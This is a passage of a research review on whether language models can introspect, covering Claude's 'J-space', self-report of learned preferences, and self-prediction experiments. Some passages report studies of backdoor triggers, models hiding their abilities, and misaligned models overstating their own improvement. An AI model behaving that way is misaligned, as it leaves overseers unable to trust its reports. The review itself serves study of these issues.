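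The heaviest form of this intervention reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but affected ordinary text prediction much less. In a set of 14 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and finding an answer in a given text. It did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 on translation, analogies, summaries, sonnets, trivia questions and a simple cipher. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when Claude could write out its steps, presumably because the written text could hold information that the J-space no longer held.

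The pattern broadly fits the theory, but the line between routine and flexible tasks may be surprising. Anthropic's plain-language summary lists recalling simple facts as something Claude does without its J-space, yet the trivia questions were among the tasks on which performance fell. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a task could count as automatic for a model if it doesn't need the J-space. That definition is usable, but it would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space circular. The researchers admit that they can't yet predict which tasks will need it.

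A more precise experiment used sentences that imply a concept, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. Claude had to name either the implied country or any other country. With "France" removed from the J-space's early layers, Claude could still name France when asked for the implied country, but was about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. Psychologists use a similar test on people, who are thought to need awareness of a word that has just been suggested to avoid saying it, but not to blurt it out. For this task at least, Claude relied on the J-space to avoid the implied answer.

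Removing J-space contents also changed how Claude described itself. When asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, Claude normally used the vocabulary of thoughts and feelings, but after the removal it wrote in a detached, mechanical way. Its description of a person opening a letter from a long-lost acquaintance changed in the same way. The J-space therefore seems to supply the language of thoughts and feelings whether Claude is describing itself or someone else, and the result does not show that Claude's descriptions of itself are accurate.

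### Thinking on request

The researchers tested directed modulation by having Claude copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while thinking about something else. When they told it to concentrate on citrus fruits, it copied the sentence correctly, and "orange" was the top word in the lens readout in the middle of "crookedly". When they told it to work out 3² − 2, it again copied the sentence with no sign in the output that it was calculating, but the readout at the same place went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" over successive layers.

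Claude is worse at keeping a concept out of its thoughts. The concept almost never appeared when it wasn't mentioned. When Claude was told to ignore it as irrelevant, it appeared to some extent, but much less than when Claude was told to concentrate on it. Telling Claude not to think about it worked hardly better than just mentioning it. People have the same trouble when told not to think of a white bear.

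In one version, where suppression nearly always failed, Claude's J-space also contained signs of annoyance. "Damn" appeared in 82% of trials and words beginning with "fail" in 93%, against 30% and 17% in the base model. Neither appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. These words could be a second-order representation, in which Claude registers that it is thinking something it was told not to. But there were almost no successful trials to compare with, so the words may be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge they have not ruled this out.

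### Comparison with the brain

Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, so they are not neutral about its success. They call the discovery a landmark and think Claude meets their first criterion for consciousness in a machine, the global availability of information. They see only preliminary signs of the second, self-monitoring. They also discussed drafts with Anthropic in May and June 2026, and some of the experiments were responses to their objections.

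One objection concerned ignition. When a stimulus becomes conscious, activity in the human brain rises suddenly after about 250 milliseconds and spreads widely, whereas the response to an unnoticed stimulus stays local and dies away. Entry to the workspace should therefore be all-or-none. The researchers tested this by blending the input vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, where the J-space starts to carry readable content, the J-space activation settled on one country or the other. The rest of the activation did too, but later and less sharply. Dehaene and Naccache still think ignition has not been fully demonstrated in the model.

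Around 25 lens vectors are active in the J-space at once, compared with three or four items in human working memory, but many of them are parts of a single idea. When Claude had read only the word "shark" in a list, its J-space already contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". With unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all the layers, and one or two in any single layer. When a list of animals changed to colours, the first colour pushed most of the animals out. Tasks can also compete. The answer to a silent calculation appeared in the J-space in 95% of trials when Claude only had to calculate, but in 72% when it also had to hold a concept in mind.

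The largest difference between the brain and a transformer is recurrence. Loops between brain regions keep a thought active, while a transformer passes each token through its layers once. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that two features partly substitute for these loops, since successive layers can act as successive moments and each word the model writes becomes input for the next. Attention also lets Claude look back at earlier activations, so it has less need to keep information active. At their suggestion, Anthropic gave Claude sequences in which the first word determined the last, for instance "violin" and "river". According to Dehaene and Naccache's commentary, preliminary results indicate that removing the J-space impaired Claude's completions when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent. One would expect this result if the J-space is a workspace, even in a system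 that can look back.

### A set, a stream or a workspace

The second commentary, by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and colleagues, separates three claims. The weakest is that some representations in the model are available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters the stream and what the stream affects. The strongest is that the stream is a global workspace in the full sense, which connects separate modules and broadcasts to all of them. They find strong evidence for the first claim and suggestive evidence for the second. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the rest of the model consists of modules, which the third claim requires.

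The best evidence for a stream comes from the model's wiring. In the middle layers, feed-forward networks amplify lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions. A small group of attention heads, the units that move information between positions, also seems to specialise in J-space contents. When the researchers disabled 1% of the heads in these layers, Claude's rate of reporting an inserted concept fell from 54% to 9%, while disabling the same number of random heads did not lower it. Butlin and colleagues find this inconclusive because the heads might carry only some of the J-space. They also point out that the lens selects vectors that affect later output, so it was likely to find influential ones anyway. This objection has some force against the wiring measurements, but less against the line-break experiment, where a lens swap changed one use of a number and left another alone.

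Nanda reports that the core claims held up in an independent replication on Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives access to it, but not that every detail in the paper is right or will apply to other models. He finds the claim that this memory resembles a global workspace the least interesting. Researchers outside Anthropic can now use the method. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, demonstrates it on Qwen. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* provides a lens for an open model with about 950 billion parameters, though fitting a lens to a model does not test whether that model has a workspace.

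The lens has several faults. It has vectors only for single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black". It lists concepts without showing how they relate, and some of its readouts make no sense. It finds almost nothing in the first third of the network, which may be because there is little there to find or because the method fails there. Gurnee and colleagues have shown that it matters whether a representation is in the J-space, but they don't know what lets one in and haven't shown how being there has its effect.

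These faults make it risky to call knowledge implicit just because the lens doesn't show it. The Claude model that sometimes answered English questions in Russian is an example. In one such conversation, the natural language autoencoder described the user as Russian from the first words, before the user mentioned drinking vodka. The lens, which the researchers read at a single layer, showed nothing Russian at those positions. Claude may have had the information in a form it could not report, the lens may have missed it, or the autoencoder may have made it up. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers used the autoencoder's findings as the correct answers.

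## When can a model state what it has learned only from examples?

To test whether a model can report what it has learned, researchers can teach it something themselves, as they did with the secret-keeping models. They fine-tune it on many examples that follow a rule or express a preference, but never state the rule or preference in the training data. Then they ask the model about it in a fresh context, without the examples or the model's earlier answers.

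A model trained only on examples has gained explicit knowledge if it can state the rule behind them and use it on other tasks. A right answer could still be a lucky guess, so researchers check what the model answered before fine-tuning, or how often it gives the same answer to a question about a different rule.

### Hidden rules and hidden cities

In an early study, *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) trained GPT-3 to label strings of five words as true or false according to a simple rule, such as whether the string contains the word "lizard". They also tested the model on altered strings, such as ones with "gato" in place of "cat", to check that it had learned the intended rule and not a similar one. For ten types of rule, it labeled more than 90% of each kind of string correctly. When they asked it to state the rule, it failed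 all 200 times. Further training on correct explanations barely helped, and the model still never gave a correct rule for seven of the ten types.

GPT-3 failed even though the prompt contained labelled examples, which should have made the task easier. With such examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, GPT-4 correctly stated 72% of the rules for the types it classified best. But any reader could have worked out the rules from the examples, so this isn't evidence that GPT-4 knew anything about its own processing.

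Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, had more success with hidden facts. One of their training examples gives the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 km. No example includes the city's location, and every known city in the data is at least 2,000 km from it, so that no nearby city reveals where it is. The table shows all five of their tasks, with results for GPT-3.5.

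| Hidden fact | Training examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| City 50337 is Paris | Distances and directions to known cities | Named the right city 56% of the time |
| A coin lands heads 70% of the time | Single coin flips | Low accuracy, but the answers separated 70% coins from 80% coins in 22 of 24 models |
| A function divides by 3 and rounds down | Inputs and outputs | Stated most simple functions, struggled with more complex ones |
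| Two unnamed functions produce the outputs | Inputs and outputs, with no names | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Certain variables are 0 and others 1 | Whether sums of variables are odd or even | Gave the right value 80% probability on average |

The model could also use what it had inferred. When asked about a typical food of the hidden city, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 57%, even when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. The model therefore met both parts of the definition of explicit knowledge, though not reliably.

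The model probably worked out the hidden facts during fine-tuning, rather than by recalling its training examples and reasoning about them when questioned. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, and didn't let the model reason in writing, it did worse on every task and essentially failed on the cities, the coins and the variables.

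### Describing a disposition

A statement that City 50337 is Paris is about the world, so it isn't a self-report. Jan Betley and colleagues, in *Tell me about yourself* (2025), applied the same design to models' own dispositions. They fine-tuned models on choices between a risky and a safe option, without labelling either option as risky. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a model trained to take risks answered "Risk-seeking" when asked how it was predisposed to choose between two lotteries. A model trained on insecure code could state that its code was insecure, as *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts. In a third experiment, models learned a game in which they had to get another player to say a certain word without saying it themselves. The models then had to answer questions about the word.

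Not all of these results replicate. Betley and colleagues also trained models to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and found that the models could report having such a backdoor. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, tried this with Gemma 3 12B. The model learned to respond to the trigger almost perfectly, but did worse than the original model on questions about whether it had a backdoor.

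Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, studied a disposition that the training examples didn't display. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions. This made the models broadly harmful (they gave dangerous advice, for example), and they also rated themselves as more harmful. Across 15 models, including some trained on insecure code, self-ratings correlated at 0.79 with measured harmfulness.

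The researchers then trained the trivia models on the correct answers. Average self-rated harm fell by about three-quarters, from 0.62 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, while measured harm fell by about two-fifths, from 0.71 to 0.43. The two scales aren't directly comparable, since measured harm counts only the worst of ten answers to each prompt, but the models seem to have reported more improvement than there was.

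### Random preferences

A model asked whether it prefers risk or safety has an even chance of guessing correctly. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) made guessing much harder. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each of whom faced one kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between condos. The options differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The training data contained 50 choices per character but none of the weights.

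The weights were random, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. Common sense about condos would not help in guessing his weights.

Plunkett and colleagues first estimated, from new choices, the weights each fine-tuned model actually used. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The reports correlated with the weights in use at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The original models' reports correlated with those same weights at 0.10 and −0.01. The fine-tuned models had learned something they could report, but their reports accounted for less than a third of the variation in the weights.

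The reports improved when the researchers trained the models on the correct weights for half the characters. On the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues know of in people is about 0.80. The training also helped with 100 new characters for whom the models had learned no preferences, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71. Common sense could guide both choices and reports for these new characters, which may explain the 0.46. It doesn't explain the improvement, unless the training mainly taught the model to put its common sense into numbers.

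Without such practice, models may describe very little of what they have learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models habits such as playing down fire risks. When asked about unusual behaviour, the models described their habit less than 10% of the time, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. The researchers then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model without changing its original weights. They trained it on many fine-tuned models at once to describe each one's known habit. On models with habits that were not in its training data, the adapter raised the rate to 38% for the smallest size and 77% for the largest.

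The adapter also produces false reports. In another test, it led models that were hiding their abilities to admit to something like this in 33% of responses, but it also led models with other hidden problems to do so in 16%. Perez and Long's worry about side effects also seems justified. Blandfort and Pawar found in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) that training a model on records of its own behaviour changed that behaviour, so the model's reports partly described how it had behaved before the training.

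The random preferences raise a further doubt because they belong to characters. A model might store Macbeth's taste in condos as a fact about Macbeth, much as it stored the location of City 50337, and recall it without introspecting on its own decisions. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether their models introspect. They suggest that learning the weights may, as a side effect, have taught the models to report them.

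### A preference for noisy hotels

To find out what changes inside a model when its reports become accurate, David Atkinson, Dillon Plunkett and David Bau repeated the experiment on open models, mainly from the Qwen3 family. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, each character's choices follow a utility function:

U(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

xᵢ is an option's value on attribute i, minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of that attribute's range, and pᵢ is the weight the character gives it. The fraction puts every attribute on a scale from 0 to 1, so attributes measured in miles and in decibels can count equally. The character chooses the option with the higher total.

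In one of their prompts, the model, acting as Prometheus, chooses between two hotels. The table uses those hotels, but its ranges and weights are invented for illustration.

| Attribute | Range | Weight | Hotel A | Hotel B | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles from the centre | 0–10 | 80 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 22.4 | 39.2 |
| Room size (square feet) | 200–700 | 50 | 458 | 428 | 25.8 | 22.8 |
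| Guest rating (stars) | 1–5 | −40 | 4.0 | 3.1 | −30.0 | −21.0 |
| Noise (decibels) | 20–70 | 100 | 37 | 46 | 34.0 | 52.0 |
| Age (years) | 0–50 | −30 | 0 | 2 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| Total | | | | | 52.2 | 91.8 |

For noise at Hotel A, the calculation is 100 × (37 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 34. Most travellers would pick Hotel A, which is more central, larger, better rated, quieter and newer, but this Prometheus picks Hotel B, mainly because he likes noise and long walks. The training example would contain the two descriptions and the answer "B", and the model would have to infer the weights from many such choices.

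Atkinson and colleagues tracked two correlations during training. The first is between the intended weights and the weights behind the model's choices. The second is between the weights behind its choices and the weights it reports, and it measures how accurate the reports are. At checkpoint 1000, a copy of the 32-billion-parameter model saved during training, the first correlation was 0.82 and the second was only 0.25. By checkpoint 3000, the first had risen a little, to 0.92, and the second had jumped to 0.83. The researchers never trained the model to report its preferences.

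Before fine-tuning, the models already reported their preferences with some accuracy, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. Fine-tuning then changed their choices faster than their reports, so the reports became less accurate for a while. This drop was much smaller when the researchers let the models reason in writing before answering. Perhaps the models could work out their preferences by going through sample decisions earlier in training than they could state them directly. If so, the preferences were accessible at checkpoint 1000 but less explicit by Kirsh's measure.

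The delay may be specific to Qwen. In Gemma 4, the accuracy of the reports either rose together with the quality of the choices or stayed low throughout. In both families, accurate reports of random preferences appeared only in the largest models tested, with 31 or 32 billion parameters, unless the researchers restricted which layers could learn.

### Where the preferences are stored

Atkinson and colleagues also fine-tuned with adapters, so they could undo the training one layer at a time. They switched off the adapter weights in more and more layers, starting from either the first or the last of the 64, and recorded where the model's choices and reports stopped matching the intended preferences. At the later checkpoint, the mismatch began five to six layers earlier in the network than at checkpoint 1000. The preferences the model could report therefore seemed to be stored in earlier layers.

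Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the model already has mechanisms for putting information into words, and that these can only use information available early enough. A preference stored in a late layer may still change the answer from "A" to "B", but come too late for the model to describe it. This would fit with the finding that Claude's reports depend on the J-space, although they didn't test whether the preferences enter anything like the J-space.

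In a more direct test, they controlled where the preferences could be stored. When they trained all 40 layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, it learned the choices but couldn't report them accurately. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the reports became much more accurate. Having fewer trainable weights can't explain the improvement, because training only the later layers gave scores around zero or below. Because the researchers chose which layers to train, this experiment is better evidence than the first that the preferences' location matters.

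They also asked whether accurate reporters use the same parts of the network to choose and to report. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, with each pair learning the preferences of one new character. One adapter in each pair sat on top of checkpoint 1000, and the other on top of the later checkpoint. Both made good choices, but the accuracy of the reports was below 0.3 for the first and above 0.9 for the second. By turning each adapter up gradually from zero, the researchers estimated how much every component contributed to the choices, which gives a list of scores a, and to the reports, which gives a list b. The attribution similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two:

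similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value of 1 would mean that the same components contribute to the reports and the choices in the same proportions. The average was 0.34 for the accurate adapters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In the accurate adapters, contributions to both tasks peaked at layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, contributions to the reports also peaked at layer 38, but contributions to the choices peaked at layer 49.

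These scores only estimate causal effects, so the researchers checked them by intervention. They kept the components that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest of the adapter, and tested the other task. The inaccurate adapters needed 8 to 12 times as many components as the accurate ones to recover the same share of each adapter's effect.

This is some of the best evidence that a model's report can be grounded in the same stored information as its behaviour. The scores of the two groups overlap, however, so they can't serve as a lie detector for individual models. The two checkpoints may also differ in ways unrelated to grounding. Looking only at checkpoint 1000 avoids that problem, but the correlation between similarity and accuracy across the 100 characters was only 0.20.

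### Reports that point the wrong way

The mid-sized models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned the choices well, but the accuracy of their reports was clearly below zero. They tended to report the opposite of their preferences. For example, a model that kept picking noisy hotels might report a preference for quiet ones.

If the preferences had no influence on the reports, the correlation should be near zero. A negative correlation suggests that the preferences do influence the reports, but in the wrong direction, so someone who knew this could make the reports more accurate by reversing them. Such reports might be grounded, though not accurate.

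Atkinson and colleagues can't explain the negative scores. They speculate that training can create two representations of a preference, an early one that supports accurate reports and a late one that produces inaccurate reports, and that the smaller models have only the late one. Results from the 14-billion-parameter model give this some support, because its reports had negative scores when the late layers were trained but became accurate when those layers were frozen.

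If this is right, implicit knowledge doesn't become explicit by getting stronger. The smaller models chose about as well as the largest one and had more than enough information to describe themselves correctly, but they lacked a copy of it where their existing reporting mechanisms could use it properly. The 32-billion-parameter model developed such a copy after it had mastered the choices, without being trained to do so, which is close to representational redescription. But its knowledge has been shown to meet only part of the definition of explicit knowledge, because the researchers tested whether the model could state its preferences, not whether it could use them on a third task.

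### Stored knowledge or monitoring?

A model may describe its decisions accurately without having observed them. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that fine-tuning could make a model take risks and separately teach it that "I am risk-seeking" is true. The report would then be correct because both effects have the same cause, not because the model detected its own tendency. Betley and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't tell these possibilities apart.

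The difference matters in unfamiliar situations. Someone who has read that people overestimate the risk of whatever comes easily to mind can correctly guess that they do it too, without having noticed themselves doing it. But the guess would be wrong on any occasion when they weren't doing it. Similarly, a model with a stored description of itself could keep repeating it in a setting where it behaves differently. The models that Vaugrante and colleagues retrained may be an example, if the second round of training changed their self-descriptions more than their behavior.

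A simple mechanism could produce the risk-seeking results. Wang and colleagues compared what an adapter added to Gemma's activations when the model processed a training example and when it processed an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions had almost the same direction in both cases, so fine-tuning had in effect given the model a permanent steering vector. When they applied the logit lens to the vector from a model trained to be careful, the top tokens included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

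Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended this to insecure code and the word game. They used the smallest possible adapter, in a single layer. For an input x, an adapter changes a layer's output from Wx to

Wx + c · B(Ax)

where W is the original weight matrix, A and B are the new weights, and c is a constant. In the smallest version, Ax is a single number and B is a single vector, so the adapter can only add more or less of that one vector. The table shows the proportion of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour.

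| What the researchers added | Risk | Insecure code | Word game ("ring") | Word game ("spring") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large adapter in all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Smallest adapter in one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| One trained steering vector | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The vectors for risk and for insecure code were nearly at right angles. Removing one from the other barely changed the results, and a vector for one behaviour had little effect on reports about the other. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that models learn a separate self-description for each domain and have no general self-awareness.

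Researchers disagree about how to interpret the single vector. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* treats it as a sign that models know their dispositions partly through the same sort of introspection that lets them notice a concept inserted into their activations. A more modest explanation seems at least as good. A vector that represents risk makes risk more prominent in everything the model does, including its answer to "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" The answer would be grounded in the vector, but it wouldn't meet Lindsey's condition of metacognitive representation.

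This explanation doesn't extend easily to the random preferences. With 100 characters and five weights each, the model has to store 500 numbers. One constant vector would push every character in the same direction, but the model must retrieve different weights for Prometheus than for Macbeth. The shared components that Atkinson and colleagues found also count against the idea that fine-tuning taught the choices and the reports separately. But they don't show that the model monitors its decisions, since it could look up the same stored weights both to choose and to report.

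One way to look for monitoring is to change how a model decides, without further training, and see whether its reports change to match. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) did this with steering vectors in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models played two games in which they could try for a bigger reward, by turning over more cards or pumping up a balloon further, at the risk of losing the reward. They also filled in two questionnaires about personality and risk.

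Vectors built from the models' own choices in the games changed their behaviour in all 16 comparisons but had little effect on their self-reports in the questionnaires. Vectors built from descriptions of risk-taking people changed the self-reports in 31 of 40 comparisons and the behaviour in none. The researchers could usually make a model describe itself as cautious while it took more risks, or the other way round, by combining the two kinds of vector with opposite signs. So no single "risk" vector controls both self-reports and behaviour in these models.

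The apparent conflict with Wang and colleagues may arise because the vectors come from different sources. Fine-tuning on many kinds of risky choice may favour a general concept of risk, because the examples have that in common. A vector from one card game can be much narrower. Those that Kocielnik and colleagues built kept only 7% of their effect when the model switched to the other game. If a model turns over more cards but takes no more risks elsewhere, its unchanged questionnaire answers may be accurate. Asking it how many cards it expects to turn over would be a fairer test.

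## Can a model predict and explain its own behaviour better than an outsider can?

Researchers can check a model's prediction of how many cards it will turn over by letting it play and counting them. A correct prediction would still be weak evidence of self-knowledge, because anyone who knows how such games usually go might have guessed the same number. Nisbett and Bellows addressed this problem by asking outsiders to make the same judgements as their subjects. Several research groups have since used much the same method to test language models for privileged access.

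The basic test needs two models, M1 and M2. Both learn from the same examples of M1's behaviour, and both then predict what M1 will do in new cases. If acc(X, Y) is the accuracy with which X predicts Y, then M1's advantage is

acc(M1, M1) − acc(M2, M1)

Without training on examples of M1's answers, M2 might predict them less accurately than M1 does simply because it had no examples to learn from. If M1 still predicts its own answers better after both models have trained, it seems to have something that the examples don't contain. Researchers disagree about what that is.

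### Predicting the second letter

In *Looking Inward*, Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models on 30,000 questions about their own answers. A question might give the words "Near the summits of Mount" and ask for the second character of the model's reply. If the model would continue with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Other questions asked whether the model would reply with an even number, pick B or D in a multiple-choice test, or choose the more wealth-seeking of two options.

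The questions were about a property of the reply because a model could answer "What would you reply?" by ignoring those words and just replying. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. The test used the same properties as the training data but different sets of prompts.

Before training, the models did about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 33% to 49%. The table shows how well GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B predict each other.

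| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the advantage. A shortage of examples can't explain it either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving at 35%, after about 10,000 examples. GPT-4 also had an advantage in predicting itself, but GPT-3.5's advantage was under one percentage point.

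The models' calibration also suggests that they were doing more than recalling their training. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it is well calibrated, it should predict that the second letter of its answer will be "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. The training data contained only each model's most likely answer, which gave no information about these proportions. Yet training Llama on its own behaviour reduced the average error in the predicted proportions from 23 percentage points to under 9. Training a different model on the same data brought the error down only to 21.

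The other result bears on whether a model merely stores a description of itself. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and changed how it replied by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any new questions about its own behaviour. On prompts where its replies had changed, its predictions matched the new replies 35% of the time and the old ones 22%. A model that relied on a stored description should have kept predicting its old replies.

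### Predicting by doing

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. In the Mount Fuji example, the middle layers would work out "Fuji" and later layers would extract the "u", much as Claude works out "spider" before answering "8". This would explain why the models failed on longer replies, since a model may be able to compute one word silently before answering but can't compute a whole film review that way. The models could not beat the most-common-answer rule at predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in their story, or the length of their response.

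Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would count as privileged access but deny that it involves second-order computation. A person asked "Which animal would you name if someone asked you for one?" can just think of an animal. This method is reliable and works only for that person, but it doesn't require them to represent their own habits.

The objection seems right under the strict definitions. Answering "What is the second letter of the next word in this sentence?" takes almost the same computation, and that question doesn't mention the model. On a looser definition, simulation still gives a model true information about itself, and its reports will change as its behaviour changes. But the information isn't much use to anyone else yet. As *Looking Inward* concedes, someone who wants to know what a model would say to a short prompt can give it the prompt.

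### The similarity confound

If you ask a woman from Lyon what people eat for breakfast, her answer will probably match her own breakfast better than the answer of a man from Osaka would. She is describing breakfast in general rather than looking inward, but her idea of breakfast has the same source as her habits, so her sister's answer would match just as well.

A language model could also predict itself best just by guessing what anyone would say, because models with different training data may differ in what they take to be an obvious continuation. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, think this similarity confound may affect the results of *Looking Inward*, which compared GPT-4o and Llama, two models that are not closely related. The experiment with changed behaviour doesn't remove the problem, because fine-tuning that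 changes a model's replies could also change its idea of an obvious reply.

To control for similarity, Song, Mahowald and Hu tested 21 open models from four families, with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. Some were near-twins that differed only in the random numbers from which their training started. The subject was grammar, where a model's implicit knowledge is easy to measure. Take a pair of sentences such as "The keys are here" (S₁) and "The keys is here" (S₂). A model that has learned the rule should give the correct one a higher probability, and the strength of its preference is

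ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English, with "1" or "2" as the possible answers. They put the question in both orders, so that a habit of answering "1" would cancel out. If p₁ is the prompt that lists S₁ first and p₂ the prompt that lists it second, the stated preference is

ΔMeta = ½ [log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁) + log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂)]

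They then correlated each model's stated preferences with the direct preferences of every model, including its own. If a model can introspect, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than those of a nearly identical model.

A model's stated judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of near-twins or other models in its family. The match was significantly weaker only with unrelated models, where the correlation was just 0.03 lower. After the researchers adjusted for how similar the models' probabilities were, models matched themselves slightly less well than expected. The results were much the same when the models chose between two words to continue a text, whether the text was from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense or random words.

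All the models judged grammar better than chance by both methods, so they had not misunderstood the questions. But the two methods often disagreed about which sentence was better, and even within a single model the correlation between them never exceeded 0.25. Song, Mahowald and Hu conclude that the "explicit" knowledge a model uses to answer questions about grammar is separate from the "implicit" knowledge it uses to produce sentences. This is a milder version of a model reciting a rule and then breaking it.

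A whole sentence's probability may be an odd thing to ask a model for, because the model would have to add it up over many tokens. The choice between two words avoids this problem, since the model computes both probabilities in a single step. A stronger objection to the study is that nobody had trained these models to report on themselves, whereas GPT-4o and Llama needed such training before they could do it. With correlations this low, the study might also have missed a small advantage.

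### Labels from a model's own activations

Anyone can observe a model's behaviour, so it's hard to use behaviour to test for private knowledge. Other researchers have instead asked models to predict facts about their own activations. They borrowed the method from neurofeedback, in which people watch a score derived from their brain activity and try to change it. Someone who is afraid of spiders might learn to lower a fear score while looking at pictures of them.

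Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, used sentences about moral and immoral acts, such as telling a crying baby that one loves her or hates her. For each sentence they averaged the model's activations at one layer, which gives a vector h̄, and measured how far it pointed in some direction w:

label = 1 if w · h̄ is above a cut-off, and 0 otherwise

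The prompt showed the model a series of labelled sentences without saying what the labels meant, and the model had to label a new sentence. In some tests, w was the direction that best separated moral from immoral sentences. In others, it was a principal component, one of the directions along which the activations vary most.

Llama 3.1 8B got better at monitoring its own activations as the number of examples grew. It learned the moral direction fastest, and did better on components that explained more of the variation. Its performance stayed well below the best that the activations would allow. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor a small part of their activations, which they call a "metacognitive space".

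Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, chose a subtler property. They gave models false claims, such as "According to Encyclopedia Britannica, the capital of France is New York", and then asked for the capital. While the model reasoned its way to an answer, they used Patchscopes to turn its activations into text and counted how often each city appeared. The dominance of a belief b is

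BD(b) = (number of decoded activations that produce b) / (number of decoded activations)

Adding an activation that encoded the rejected answer made the model more likely to give that answer, so the measure captures something that affects behaviour. The researchers then sorted the dominance scores into low, medium and high, showed the model 30 questions labelled with these categories, and asked it to predict the category for new ones. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B were right between 42% and 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

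### What the words give away

A model may not need access to its activations to predict these labels, even though the researchers computed the labels from activations. If w separates moral from immoral sentences, a reader who notices that the sentences labelled 1 are all about kindness can predict the labels without knowing anything about the network. Singh and colleagues tested for such shortcuts in two ways.

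They first shuffled the moral labels at random, then computed w. The resulting direction in the model's activation space has no meaning, but a model that could read its own activations could in principle learn to report it. Accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label.

This control doesn't rule out the possibility that models have access only to meaningful or prominent directions, as Ji-An and colleagues concluded. But those are the directions an outsider is most likely to infer from the sentences, so these labels can't show whether the model has any access of its own.

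For the principal components, Singh and colleagues trained a probe on the input vectors alone, before any layer had processed them. With the same number of examples, it predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. They also trained two probes to predict the belief scores, each using only the vectors for two names. One received the subject of the question and the false answer (such as "France" and "Rome"), and the other received the true and false answers. Neither received the rest of the prompt, including who had made the false claim. The table shows how often each method predicted the right score.

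| Method | Llama, true answer | Llama, false answer | Gemma, true answer | Gemma, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
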